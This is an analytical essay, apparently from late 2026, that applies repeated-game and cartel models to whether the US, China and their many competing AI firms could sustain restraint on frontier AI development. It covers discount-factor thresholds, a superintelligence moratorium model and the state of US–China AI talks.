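# Many-player and two-level repeated games between rival states with competing AI firms

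## The players and the basic repeated game

In game theory, a repeated game is one that the same players play many times, so that each can later reward or punish what another does now. Repeated games are a standard way to explain how two rivals that distrust each other can keep an agreement without a court to enforce it. Arguments for restraint in artificial intelligence often rest on this idea. Restraint means any limit that a developer or a state accepts on building, releasing or using advanced AI. In the usual argument, the two players are the United States and China, and they practice bilateral reciprocity, in which each holds back as long as the other does.

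But companies, not governments, train the leading models, and they compete with one another both within each country and across the Pacific. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed tomorrow that nobody under their jurisdiction would train a model more capable than the best one now on the market. The limit would bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google almost at once. By the measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about three months behind the public frontier in early December 2026, and Amazon was about six months behind. At that pace, the limit would start to bind both of them during 2027 and many other companies later. Developers in other countries could continue to train more capable models.

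### Who the players are

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) names three US companies that began as model builders (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and four US technology giants that started building models later (Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia). Gul judges that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are really competing at the frontier. Test results mostly support this. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs the same tests on all the major models, found in late October that Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on its index. Three weeks later, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and then Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

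The Chinese list is longer. Besides Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, Gul names Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun, Baichuan and MiniMax, and companies from other industries keep joining them. DeepSeek itself grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Xiaomi, which makes consumer products, released its first models in 2025. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, after training it entirely on Chinese chips. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big companies from other parts of the tech industry, though these may overlap with Gul's. An agreement that listed the Chinese firms by name would probably be out of date within a year. Relying on American control of the chip supply would also leave out at least LongCat.

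Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) encountered the same contrast when they gathered 44 policy and company documents from the two countries for *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They chose three established firms to represent the American frontier, but drew on a wider range of companies for China's more scattered industry.

How far behind the Chinese firms are depends heavily on the measure. For each model with open weights (published parameters that anyone can download, run and modify), Raschka counts the days since a proprietary model on public sale first reached the same score. On 3 December, the count for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days. Epoch AI, a research institute, put the average lag of the best open-weight models at four months in the first part of 2026. Kimi was 12 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index in October,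 whereas the best open-weight model had been 3 points behind on the index's previous set of tests. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at around 3 percent.

The set of frontier developers, the firms whose models are among the most capable in the world, changes with the ability that a limit is meant to cover. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, reports user votes on Arena, a website that shows people two anonymous answers and asks which they prefer. In late November, Moonshot's older Kimi K3 had 1488 points there and Google's leading model had 1527. The gap is under 3 percent, and by the usual formula for such ratings it means that voters would pick the Google model in about 56 of 100 direct comparisons. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports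 a much larger gap in an official UK–US test of cyberattack ability in July, where Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. Yet in October, Kimi K3's successor beat every American model on one test of work in a computer terminal.

| Developer | Country | Model | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 | First on the Artificial Analysis index, November |
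| OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Astra | Second on the same index |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 points on the same index; first in Arena's user votes |
| Meta | US | Muse Wonder | Fourth in Arena's user votes |
| Amazon | US | Ergo (open weights) | 177 days behind the public frontier, per Raschka |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open weights) | 93 days behind the public frontier, per Raschka |
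| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 26th in Arena's user votes |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash (open weights) | 32 points on the October index of Artificial Analysis; the leader had 58 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 (open weights) | 32 points on the October index |

The two governments are also players, and they have begun to talk. At a Washington summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. They also planned what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary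 Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead. The two leaders disagreed on wider rules, as Euronews reports in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

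The Shenzhen promise concerns armed forces, which the two governments command directly, but a promise about training or releasing models would have to bind companies. Other countries also have developers of advanced AI, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind those developers.

### The game with two players

The simplest model leaves out the companies. Each country chooses between racing, developing AI at full speed, and pacing, developing it only as fast as safety work advances. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff. The numbers are made up, and only their order matters for the dilemma.

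| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China paces, the United States gets 3 by pacing and 5 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. Racing is better either way, and the same holds for China, so both race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story of two prisoners who each do better by betraying the other. Game theorists call the 5 the temptation, the 3 the reward and the 1 the punishment.

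The payoffs are open to dispute. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect that AI systems far beyond human ability would by default escape human control. A government that shared this belief would value racing alone at much less than 5, because the winner of the race would lose too. If this temptation payoff is low enough, there is no dilemma. The model fits governments that see some danger in racing but still think a lead is worth having.

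Now the two countries play the same game repeatedly. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a player values a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff in this one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 now. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the game will end before the next round.

Repetition makes punishment possible. The harshest version is grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until anyone defects and then never cooperating again. Suppose both countries follow it, and compare what one of them gets by pacing forever with what it gets by breaking the deal today:

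- Pacing forever brings the reward every round: reward + δ × reward + δ² × reward and so on, which adds up to reward / (1 − δ).
- Racing now brings the temptation once and the punishment in every later round: temptation + δ × punishment / (1 − δ).

Cooperation holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms with δ gives the condition

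**δ ≥ (temptation − reward) / (temptation − punishment)**

The numerator is what a country gains in the round when it cheats, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls from that round to each later one. With the payoffs in the table, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. A country with δ = 0.6 gets 7.5 by pacing and 6.5 by cheating, so it keeps the deal. At δ = 0.4 it gets 5 by pacing and about 5.7 by cheating, so it races.

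The threat is credible because, once both sides are racing, neither gains by pacing alone. But the result depends on two assumptions that fit AI badly. One is that each side detects cheating after a single round. If detection took two rounds, the cheater would get the temptation payoff twice, the condition would become δ² ≥ 0.5, and the threshold would rise to about 0.71. Raschka's lags count only models on public sale, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A rival government that watched only public releases would therefore be late to learn that a deal had been broken.

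The other assumption is that the game has no known end. In a known last round, neither side can be punished later for racing, so both race. Because both expect this, neither has a reason to pace in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Barnett and Scher describe a possible ending of this kind in a scenario where the US government races to build advanced AI and uses it to take unilateral control of AI development worldwide. A government that thought it was close to that point would care little about later punishment.

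The folk theorem, the general result on repeated games, is that players who are patient enough and can observe one another can sustain cooperation. Many other outcomes are also equilibria, meaning that no player gains by departing from them alone. Racing in every round is one of them, however patient the players are. A δ above the threshold therefore makes restraint possible, but both sides still have to settle on it and believe that the other has too.

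### Where two players stop being enough

Gul's map alone has seven American and fifteen Chinese developers. In a two-player game, punishment falls on the cheater, but when one of twenty-two firms responds to a rival's cheating by racing, it also hurts every firm that kept to the limit. Each firm also has many others to watch. The threshold of 0.5 is for two players, and adding more can change it.

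The payoff table also treats each country as a single decision-maker. In practice, a government that wants to pace needs its companies to go along, and their calculations can differ from its own. Suppose Washington has a δ of 0.6 and one of its AI firms, short of money or about to be overtaken, has a δ of 0.4. With identical payoffs, the government would keep the deal and the firm would break it. Their payoffs probably differ too. OpenAI loses customers if Anthropic pulls ahead of it, much as it would if Moonshot did, but for Washington, Anthropic overtaking OpenAI is a domestic matter. Gul writes that the Chinese companies compete with one another as fiercely as with their foreign rivals. Barnett and Scher ask how to reduce racing between nations and between domestic firms, but they treat these as questions for separate scenarios, while in December 2026 both races are under way at once.

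A developer outside both countries, not being party to the deal, could be a free-rider, benefiting from others' restraint without restraining itself. It could also start from existing models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, when the model was 64 days behind the public frontier, and Amazon released those of Ergo on 1 December. Anyone with enough computing power can build on these weights, and neither government can recall the copies.

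There are five competing views on how all this affects the prospects for restraint. The first is that two governments are enough, because the leading firms are all under the authority of Washington or Beijing. The second is that more players make restraint fail, since each added developer is one more that may be tempted to race. The third is that domestic politics decides the outcome, because a government can promise abroad only what its own firms, legislators and voters will let it deliver. The fourth is that firms can restrain one another, even where governments do little. The fifth is that third countries decide the outcome, because a limit on American and Chinese developers is worth keeping only while nobody outside it can catch up.

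## The view that two governments are enough

The case for leaving restraint to Washington and Beijing starts with the concentration of advanced AI in their two countries. All twenty-two companies on Gul's map are American or Chinese. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the race with only two countries because the necessary computing power and talent are so concentrated. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) concludes that neither country can deal with the risks alone and that the hardest problems of oversight require both to be directly involved.

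The view also relies on each state's power over its own firms. Werbach notes that Beijing already assesses public chatbots before licensing them and requires companies to register their algorithms. Washington decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and in 2026 it began to take an interest in models too. In April, Anthropic announced that it had built Mythos, a model it considered too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that the administration's second thoughts led to an executive order for 30 days of government oversight before a release, though companies take part voluntarily. If both states could turn such powers into binding limits, the companies' separate calculations would no longer matter, only the governments' discount factors.

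Two players also find it easier to see and respond to each other's moves. If a model exceeds a limit that every American company has kept to, Washington will mainly suspect China and can respond with a measure aimed at China alone, such as a tighter chip rule. The two governments also share some fears. Werbach points out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent accidental nuclear war and slow the spread of nuclear weapons while they remained enemies. He sees the closest parallel in AI systems that act in ways their makers did not intend, or that help terrorists.

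### Why a small group could be enough

If two countries restrained themselves, the others would benefit without having to do the same. The two could still be better off than if nobody held back. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), using dilemmas in which many people each decide whether to hold back. He asked for the smallest number of people who, by holding back together, would be better off than if nobody did, even if the rest carried on as before. A group of that size is the minimum coalition.

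Two large countries might be such a coalition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American firms do 60 percent of frontier development, Chinese firms 30 percent and everyone else 10 percent. Stopping all of it would reduce the danger to each country by an amount worth 10, and stopping part of it would bring a proportional part of that benefit. Each country that holds back loses 7. If the United States holds back alone, it gains 6 and loses 7, so it is 1 worse off. If both countries hold back, each gains 9 and loses 7, so each is 2 better off even though the rest of the world does nothing.

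Both countries would still be tempted to cheat. If China went back to racing while the United States held back, China would get 6 instead of 2. The grim trigger condition from the two-player game therefore requires China to have a δ of at least (6 − 2) / (6 − 0), or about 0.67. The United States would get only 3 by cheating, because its own firms do most of the frontier work, so it needs a δ of only 0.33. The bargain also depends on the outsiders staying small. Once they do 30 percent of frontier development, the two countries give up 7 by holding back and gain at most 7 in return.

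Kenneth Oye, a political scientist, gave three reasons for preferring small groups in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985). As the number of states grows, it becomes harder for them to identify common interests, more likely that at least one will not comply, and harder to punish that one without hurting the others. A natural remedy is to negotiate among fewer states, but Oye warned that this usually means smaller gains. For AI, the size of that loss depends on what the states agree to limit, since outsiders matter much less to a promise about nuclear launches than to one about which models exist.

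### A model of a moratorium on superintelligence

Roussel and colleagues go further and argue that each of two rival states could want a moratorium on superintelligence for selfish reasons. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. Two of the seven authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence in October 2025, but the argument rests on mathematics that anyone can check.

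Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses once between racing and pausing. Pausing means taking every precaution, so a pausing state can still win, but more slowly and safely. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of what it has built. The payoffs are:

- 1 for winning safely.
- 1 − W for losing to a rival that keeps control. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
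- −C for both states if the winner loses control. C can be greater than 1, because human extinction would be worse than victory is good.

The last two parameters are Δ, the leading state's advantage in capability, and σ, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). If σ is 0.1 and the two states are equally capable, racing raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

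The table gives one state's expected payoff when the two are level and the winner takes everything, first for C = 1 and then for C = 3.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause, C = 1** | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| **Race, C = 1** | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| **Pause, C = 3** | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| **Race, C = 3** | 0.33 | −0.03 |

When losing control is only as bad as winning is good, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When losing control is three times as bad, a state does better by racing only if its rival races. Joint pausing and joint racing are then both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust, because each state mainly needs to believe that the other will pause. The prisoner's dilemma becomes Trust when C, the harm of losing control relative to the benefit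 of winning, reaches about 1.6. Above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

The general condition for a state to keep to a joint pause is

**C ≥ (W / r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1**

where r is the risk from racing (0.15 here) and q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. Fear of catastrophe has to outweigh the extra chance of victory. More uncertainty helps: doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the threshold from 1.6 to 0.8. Cutting the winner's advantage to 0.7 has almost the same effect. But a government that puts the risk of racing at 5 percent instead of 15 has a threshold of 2.9. The 15 percent is the authors' own estimate, based on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of such disasters.

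A clear lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. With Δ at 0.2, the leader wins 88 percent of the time if both pause. It will pause even against a racing rival once C passes 1.4, while the laggard pauses only from 3.6. In between, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up, an outcome the paper calls Subversion. This complicates US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's argument in May that Washington could hold AI talks with Beijing because "we are in the lead", as reported in CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). A lead may well make American officials more willing to talk, but by the same logic it gives Chinese officials a reason to use the time to catch up. One ChinaFile contributor saw Mythos add urgency to China's own work on offensive cyber tools.

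The paper leaves games with more than two countries to future work, but suggests that extra players would shrink the range in which a moratorium is rational. Extending its formula to *n* equally capable countries partly supports this. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the threshold for C rises from 1.6 for two countries to 2.5 for three, because each has a smaller chance of winning a joint pause and so less to lose by racing. However many countries join, the threshold never goes above 4.2. If C were 2, two countries could keep a pause but three could not, while if C were 5, any number could. In practice the countries would disagree about C, and the least worried of them could break the pause for everyone.

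The model's outcome therefore depends on how bad governments think a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues believe that this perceived harm is growing. They cite the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, President Biden's October 2023 executive order, and the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed a month later at Bletchley Park in Britain. Most of this evidence is Western, and much of the policy did not last. Werbach describes how the Trump administration rolled back American work on AI governance to win the race. Mythos then made the same administration somewhat more cautious again, which suggests that officials' estimates of C can change quickly in either direction.

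The model is also a one-shot game, so punishment and reciprocity play no part in it. A state pauses because it fears what it might build, and a government that is not afraid enough will not pause. To keep such a government in a deal, the other side would need some way to respond to a broken promise, and the promises would have to be specific enough that a violation is clear.

### What the two governments have agreed

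In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Werbach calls this a signed agreement that only a human could launch a nuclear strike, while ChinaFile's contributor calls it a joint statement. It covers a decision that both governments already controlled, and it has no provision for inspections. Still, it achieved more than their only round of AI talks that year, in Geneva. ChinaFile's contributor writes that those talks made no meaningful progress and that diplomats, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation.

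In Beijing in May 2026, at the first of their three meetings so far this year, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start talks between their governments on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed this without giving details. Bessent said the "two AI superpowers" would set up a protocol of best practices to keep models away from non-state actors, but neither side published one at the time. Researchers at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

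The two sides held a first conversation about AI in September, during their eighth round of trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where he spoke of keeping AI development "always under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Trump had written in a post beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

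That visit produced the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews, quotes the two governments' announcements, which match closely. The dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House wrote that the next exchange would come by November, while the Chinese State Council wrote that it would come in November. Berkowitz reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

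The incident channel is the more practical of the two, since each side could use it to warn the other before an accident looked like an attack. But it is very incomplete. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), by mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff it, what kind of incident would call for a warning, or what either side should do after receiving one. A government that stayed silent about an escaped model could say that the event did not meet the threshold, and nobody could cite a text that proved otherwise.

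On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public account of what the dialogue is for. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list these subjects. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), on ChinaTechNews, describes the dialogue as having no commitment to slow AI development.

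Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but had not defined the minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress the technology. The clearest result was the understanding on military AI, which Bessent described the next day, but his wording leaves its scope open. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also as referring only to "major" military actions. A drone that picks its own target might violate the first version but not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained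 how the understanding will work.

It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes wrote that the governments had announced no separate date for it, and there seems to be no public report of a session since. The governments may be counting the leaders' own conversation as the dialogue. AsiaOne mentions tariff cuts and the trade truce as the unfinished business for the coming G20 summit.

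### No limit yet on what a company may build

None of these steps restricts what any company may train or release. Nothing Anthropic or Moonshot did in 2026 put its government in breach of a promise to the other government. The two governments have not tried to restrain frontier AI through reciprocity, so there is no evidence either way on whether they can.

The same two governments do practice reciprocity in trade. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that they have proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and extended their truce to 10 January 2027. Each side can see whether the other has lowered a tariff, and can raise its own again if not. A comparable AI deal would need a measurable limit, perhaps on the computing power used in training, and a way to check it. George Chen, a consultant Ng interviewed,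 thinks the leaders may prefer to start with easy subjects such as farm trade to build trust for harder ones.

Supporters can reasonably answer that talking has to come first. ABC News quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, who sees the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal relationship. The moratorium model partly supports this answer. If both governments think losing control would be three times as bad as winning would be good, they are in the Trust situation, where a credible exchange about testing and incidents could move them from racing to pausing. If they think losing control would be only as bad as winning would be good, each would want to race even if it believed the other had paused, and talk alone would change little. Trump's remarks suggest that he thinks the danger is low, or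 at least that he places a high value on the lead. Xi's words about human control are more favourable to limits, but he hasn't promised any either.

It also matters whether the governments expect the race to end, because reciprocity is better suited to a race without an end. Werbach contrasts the Biden administration, which saw a race that a country could lead but perhaps never win, with the Trump administration, whose AI Action Plan is subtitled "Winning the Race". He finds China's view closer to the Biden administration's, since it treats AI more as a means of economic development than as a race to a finish line. If Washington expects to win outright, the game has a known last round, and Beijing has reason to doubt American promises even before that round.

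## The view that more players make restraint fail

In the basic game, a δ of 0.5 was enough for two players to keep a deal. Skeptics of restraint in larger groups expect this threshold to rise with each developer that joins. Economists worked out much of this argument for cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) reviews the factors that help or hinder such agreements for the European Commission, starting with the number of competitors. A pact among AI developers resembles a cartel in one respect: all members gain if all hold back, but any one of them gains more by racing while the rest comply.

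### The temptation to cheat

Suppose *n* firms sell the same product. If they all charge the monopoly price, they split a profit of M equally and each earns M/n per round. A firm that charges slightly less wins every customer and earns almost M for one round. Under grim trigger, the others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again. The temptation is M, the reward is M/n and the punishment is 0, so the condition from the two-player game becomes

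**δ ≥ (M − M/n) / (M − 0) = 1 − 1/n**

Two firms can sustain restraint only if their discount factor δ is at least 0.5, while ten firms need a δ of at least 0.9. Each of ten firms has only a tenth of the market to lose by cheating, rather than half, but a firm that cheats still captures the whole market.

The threshold is higher if the market may not last. In *Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly* (2015), the market has a chance α of disappearing before the next round, and δ measures impatience alone. The threshold is then the one for a lasting market divided by 1 − α. If α is 0.1, two firms need a δ of about 0.56, but ten need a δ of 1, which is possible only if they are not impatient at all. AI firms that expect one of them to win the race outright are in a similar position.

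Losing every customer to a slightly better offer is an extreme assumption. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a course chapter on implicit cartels, uses a milder game in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Let the price be A minus total output, and let production cost nothing. The payoffs per round are:

- Reward: A² / 4n. The cartel produces A/2, sells it at a price of A/2 and splits the profit.
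- Temptation: A²(n + 1)² / 16n². The other firms keep to their quotas, and the cheater produces whatever earns it the most.
- Punishment: A² / (n + 1)². Every firm produces whatever earns it the most, given what the others produce.

Putting these into the same condition and simplifying gives

**δ ≥ (n + 1)² / (n² + 6n + 1)**

The last column of the table uses the twenty-two companies on Gul's map.

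| Lowest δ that keeps the cartel together | 2 firms | 5 firms | 10 firms | 22 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price competition | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Quantity competition | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

An AI pact would be more like price competition if customers switched immediately to the best model, and more like quantity competition if most stayed with their supplier. Firms with a discount factor δ of 0.85 could sustain a five-firm pact in either case, but a ten-firm pact only in the case closer to quantity competition.

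### Punishing one firm hurts all of them

In the quantity game with ten firms and A = 12, each firm earns 3.6 per round while the cartel lasts. If one firm cheats, it earns 10.9 and the other nine earn 2.0 each. If they respond by ending the cartel, all ten earn 1.2. The cheater loses most of its profit, but the other nine also earn 0.8 less each than if they had ignored the cheating. *When Punishment Pays* says that defection in a larger group "effectively punishes all group members". The nine would therefore rather ignore the cheating, and a firm that expects them to do so has little reason to comply.

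A natural remedy is to tolerate a few lapses and keep holding back as long as most others do. Biologists have studied such rules in models of how animals and people come to help one another. *When is bigger better?* (Powers and Lehmann, 2016) reports that if groups form at random, the only stable rule of this kind is to help if every other member helped in the last round, a result it credits to Joshi (1987) and Boyd and Richerson (1988). Under a more tolerant rule, a member can stop helping without consequence, so members have an incentive to do so. But the strict rule spreads only if at least one group forms in which everyone already follows it, which is very unlikely even in groups of moderate size.

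Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, found that cooperation can start more easily if cooperators tend to end up in the same groups. They measure this tendency by relatedness, which runs from 0 for random groups to 1 for groups of identical members. Suppose the benefit of lasting cooperation is 100 times the loss from cooperating for one round without getting anything back. By their formula, a rule that requires 40 percent of the group to cooperate can then spread at a relatedness of about 0.10, while one that requires 80 percent needs about 0.26. However, groups with the lower threshold tolerate more free-riders and end up with more of them. Their example is American public radio, which a small fraction of its listeners pay for.

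States and firms do not inherit their strategies, and they can choose their partners. A government can negotiate first with the countries most likely to comply, which groups cooperators together as relatedness does in the biological model. This makes a small pact easier to start but does not bring in reluctant countries.

Countries in a pact can also punish only the offender, as Washington could with its chip rules. Boyd and colleagues think that direct punishment is more likely than withdrawing cooperation to sustain widespread cooperation, partly because a modest number of punishers can keep everyone else cooperating. But a chip ban takes revenue from Nvidia, while every country in the pact benefits from the discipline it creates. Powers and Lehmann describe this as second-order free-riding: members that comply but leave the punishing to others do better than those that punish, and the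 problem gets worse as the group grows.

### Watching everyone at once

Two players have only each other to watch, while twenty-two firms form 231 pairs. Having more firms also makes cheating harder to detect when outsiders can see only a total. Suppose inspectors can estimate the industry's chip use to within 5 percent. If one of two equal firms secretly uses 50 percent more chips than it declared, the total rises by 25 percent and the inspectors notice. If one of twenty-two equal firms does the same, the total rises by 2.3 percent, which is within the inspectors' margin of error.

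Bendor and Mookherjee (1987), in *Institutional Structure and the Logic of Ongoing Collective Action*, studied this problem in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with many players. Reciprocity could sustain cooperation as long as every player could perfectly trace how individual choices affected the group's payoff. Once that became uncertain, reciprocity quickly became less valuable, and rewards or penalties from a central authority became more useful. The best arrangement often combined reciprocity inside small units with a centre that rewarded or penalised members individually. A later comment, *The Long-Run Advantages of Centralization for Collective Action*, corrected a mathematical error in the paper and found that this strengthened the case for central enforcement.

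In AI, this arrangement would have to be reversed, because no authority stands above the US and Chinese governments. Each government could be the centre for its own firms, able to inspect and fine them individually, while the two governments practised reciprocity with each other.

Having more players can also help with monitoring. Powers and Lehmann cite experiments in which people judged others more accurately when they heard about them from several sources. A larger industry has more employees, customers and rival firms who could report a violation. Powers and Lehmann expect this advantage to disappear in large groups, where people have to rely on longer chains of hearsay.

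*A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods* (Wang and Zudenkova, 2014) models these two opposing effects. In each round, every member has a chance *q* of being able to provide something the whole group needs, and one contribution is enough. The others see only whether somebody provided it. A member that shirks is therefore caught only if nobody else was able to contribute, which happens with probability (1 − q)^(n−1). If *q* is 0.5, that is one in two for a pair, one in 16 for a group of five and one in 512 for a group of ten. But a member of a larger group can also count on more help in the rounds when it has nothing to give, so it has more to lose if cooperation ends. Wang and Zudenkova found that, as members are added, this benefit outweighs the greater temptation to free-ride in small groups, while the temptation outweighs the benefit in large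 ones. If cooperation is possible at all, a medium-sized group can sustain it.

One of their examples is intelligence services sharing information about a common threat. Warnings about a dangerous flaw in AI models would have the same structure, because one warning is enough to alert everyone. A limit on development has nearly the opposite structure, because one developer holding back cannot make everyone safe.

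### One racer is enough

Suppose each player complies in a given round with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all comply is about 0.90 with two players, 0.60 with ten, and 0.32 with twenty-two. Under grim trigger, the first lapse ends the pact, so it would last about ten rounds on average with two players and about two and a half with ten. For ten players to match the two-player probability of 0.90, each would have to comply with probability of about 0.99.

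This calculation holds even if no firm cheats deliberately. A firm might exceed a limit because of an accounting error or because its managers misread a rule. A pact that forgave a single lapse would last longer, but it would have the weaker incentives described above.

The assumption that each firm complies independently of the others is the weakest part of the argument. Firms in the same country would face the same inspectors and courts, so they would tend to comply or break the rules together. In the extreme case, where all the firms in each country always behave alike, the probability that all twenty-two comply rises back to 0.90.

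Whether one lapse ruins everyone's restraint also depends on where the danger comes from. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model a risk to everyone that depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of safety work, so a single developer that races ahead can undo the efforts of all the others. But if the danger grew with, for instance, the number of people using AI for fraud or cyberattacks, a pact covering nine out of ten developers could still prevent much of the harm.

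### When more players help

The thresholds for cartels rise because members divide a fixed market. Restraint can also be a public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they helped provide it. In the standard public-goods game, each player chooses whether to contribute 1, and each contribution returns *m* to every player, including the contributor. Nobody gains by contributing alone, because *m* is less than 1, but all *n* players gain if everyone contributes, because *nm* is greater than 1. In AI, contributing would mean holding back, and *m* would be the safety that each developer's restraint brings to each player.

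If everyone pays, each player gets nm − 1. A player that stops paying while the rest continue gets (n − 1)m, and after cooperation ends everyone gets 0. The usual condition becomes

**δ ≥ (1 − m) / ((n − 1)m)**

The effect of adding players depends on *m*. If *m* stays the same, each new member's contribution makes cooperation more valuable to everyone, while the gain from cheating remains 1 − *m*. If the total return *nm* stays the same, *m* falls as the group grows, so each contribution brings less to each player and the gain from cheating rises.

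| Lowest δ that keeps everyone paying | 2 players | 5 players | 10 players | 22 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each payment returns 0.6 to every player | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Each payment returns 1.5 in total | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Pecorino (1999), in *The effect of group size on public good provision*, found the same fall in a more general model. If the level of provision is fixed, the threshold goes to zero as the group grows without limit. If the group instead chooses the best level for its size, players who are patient enough can still cooperate in the limit.

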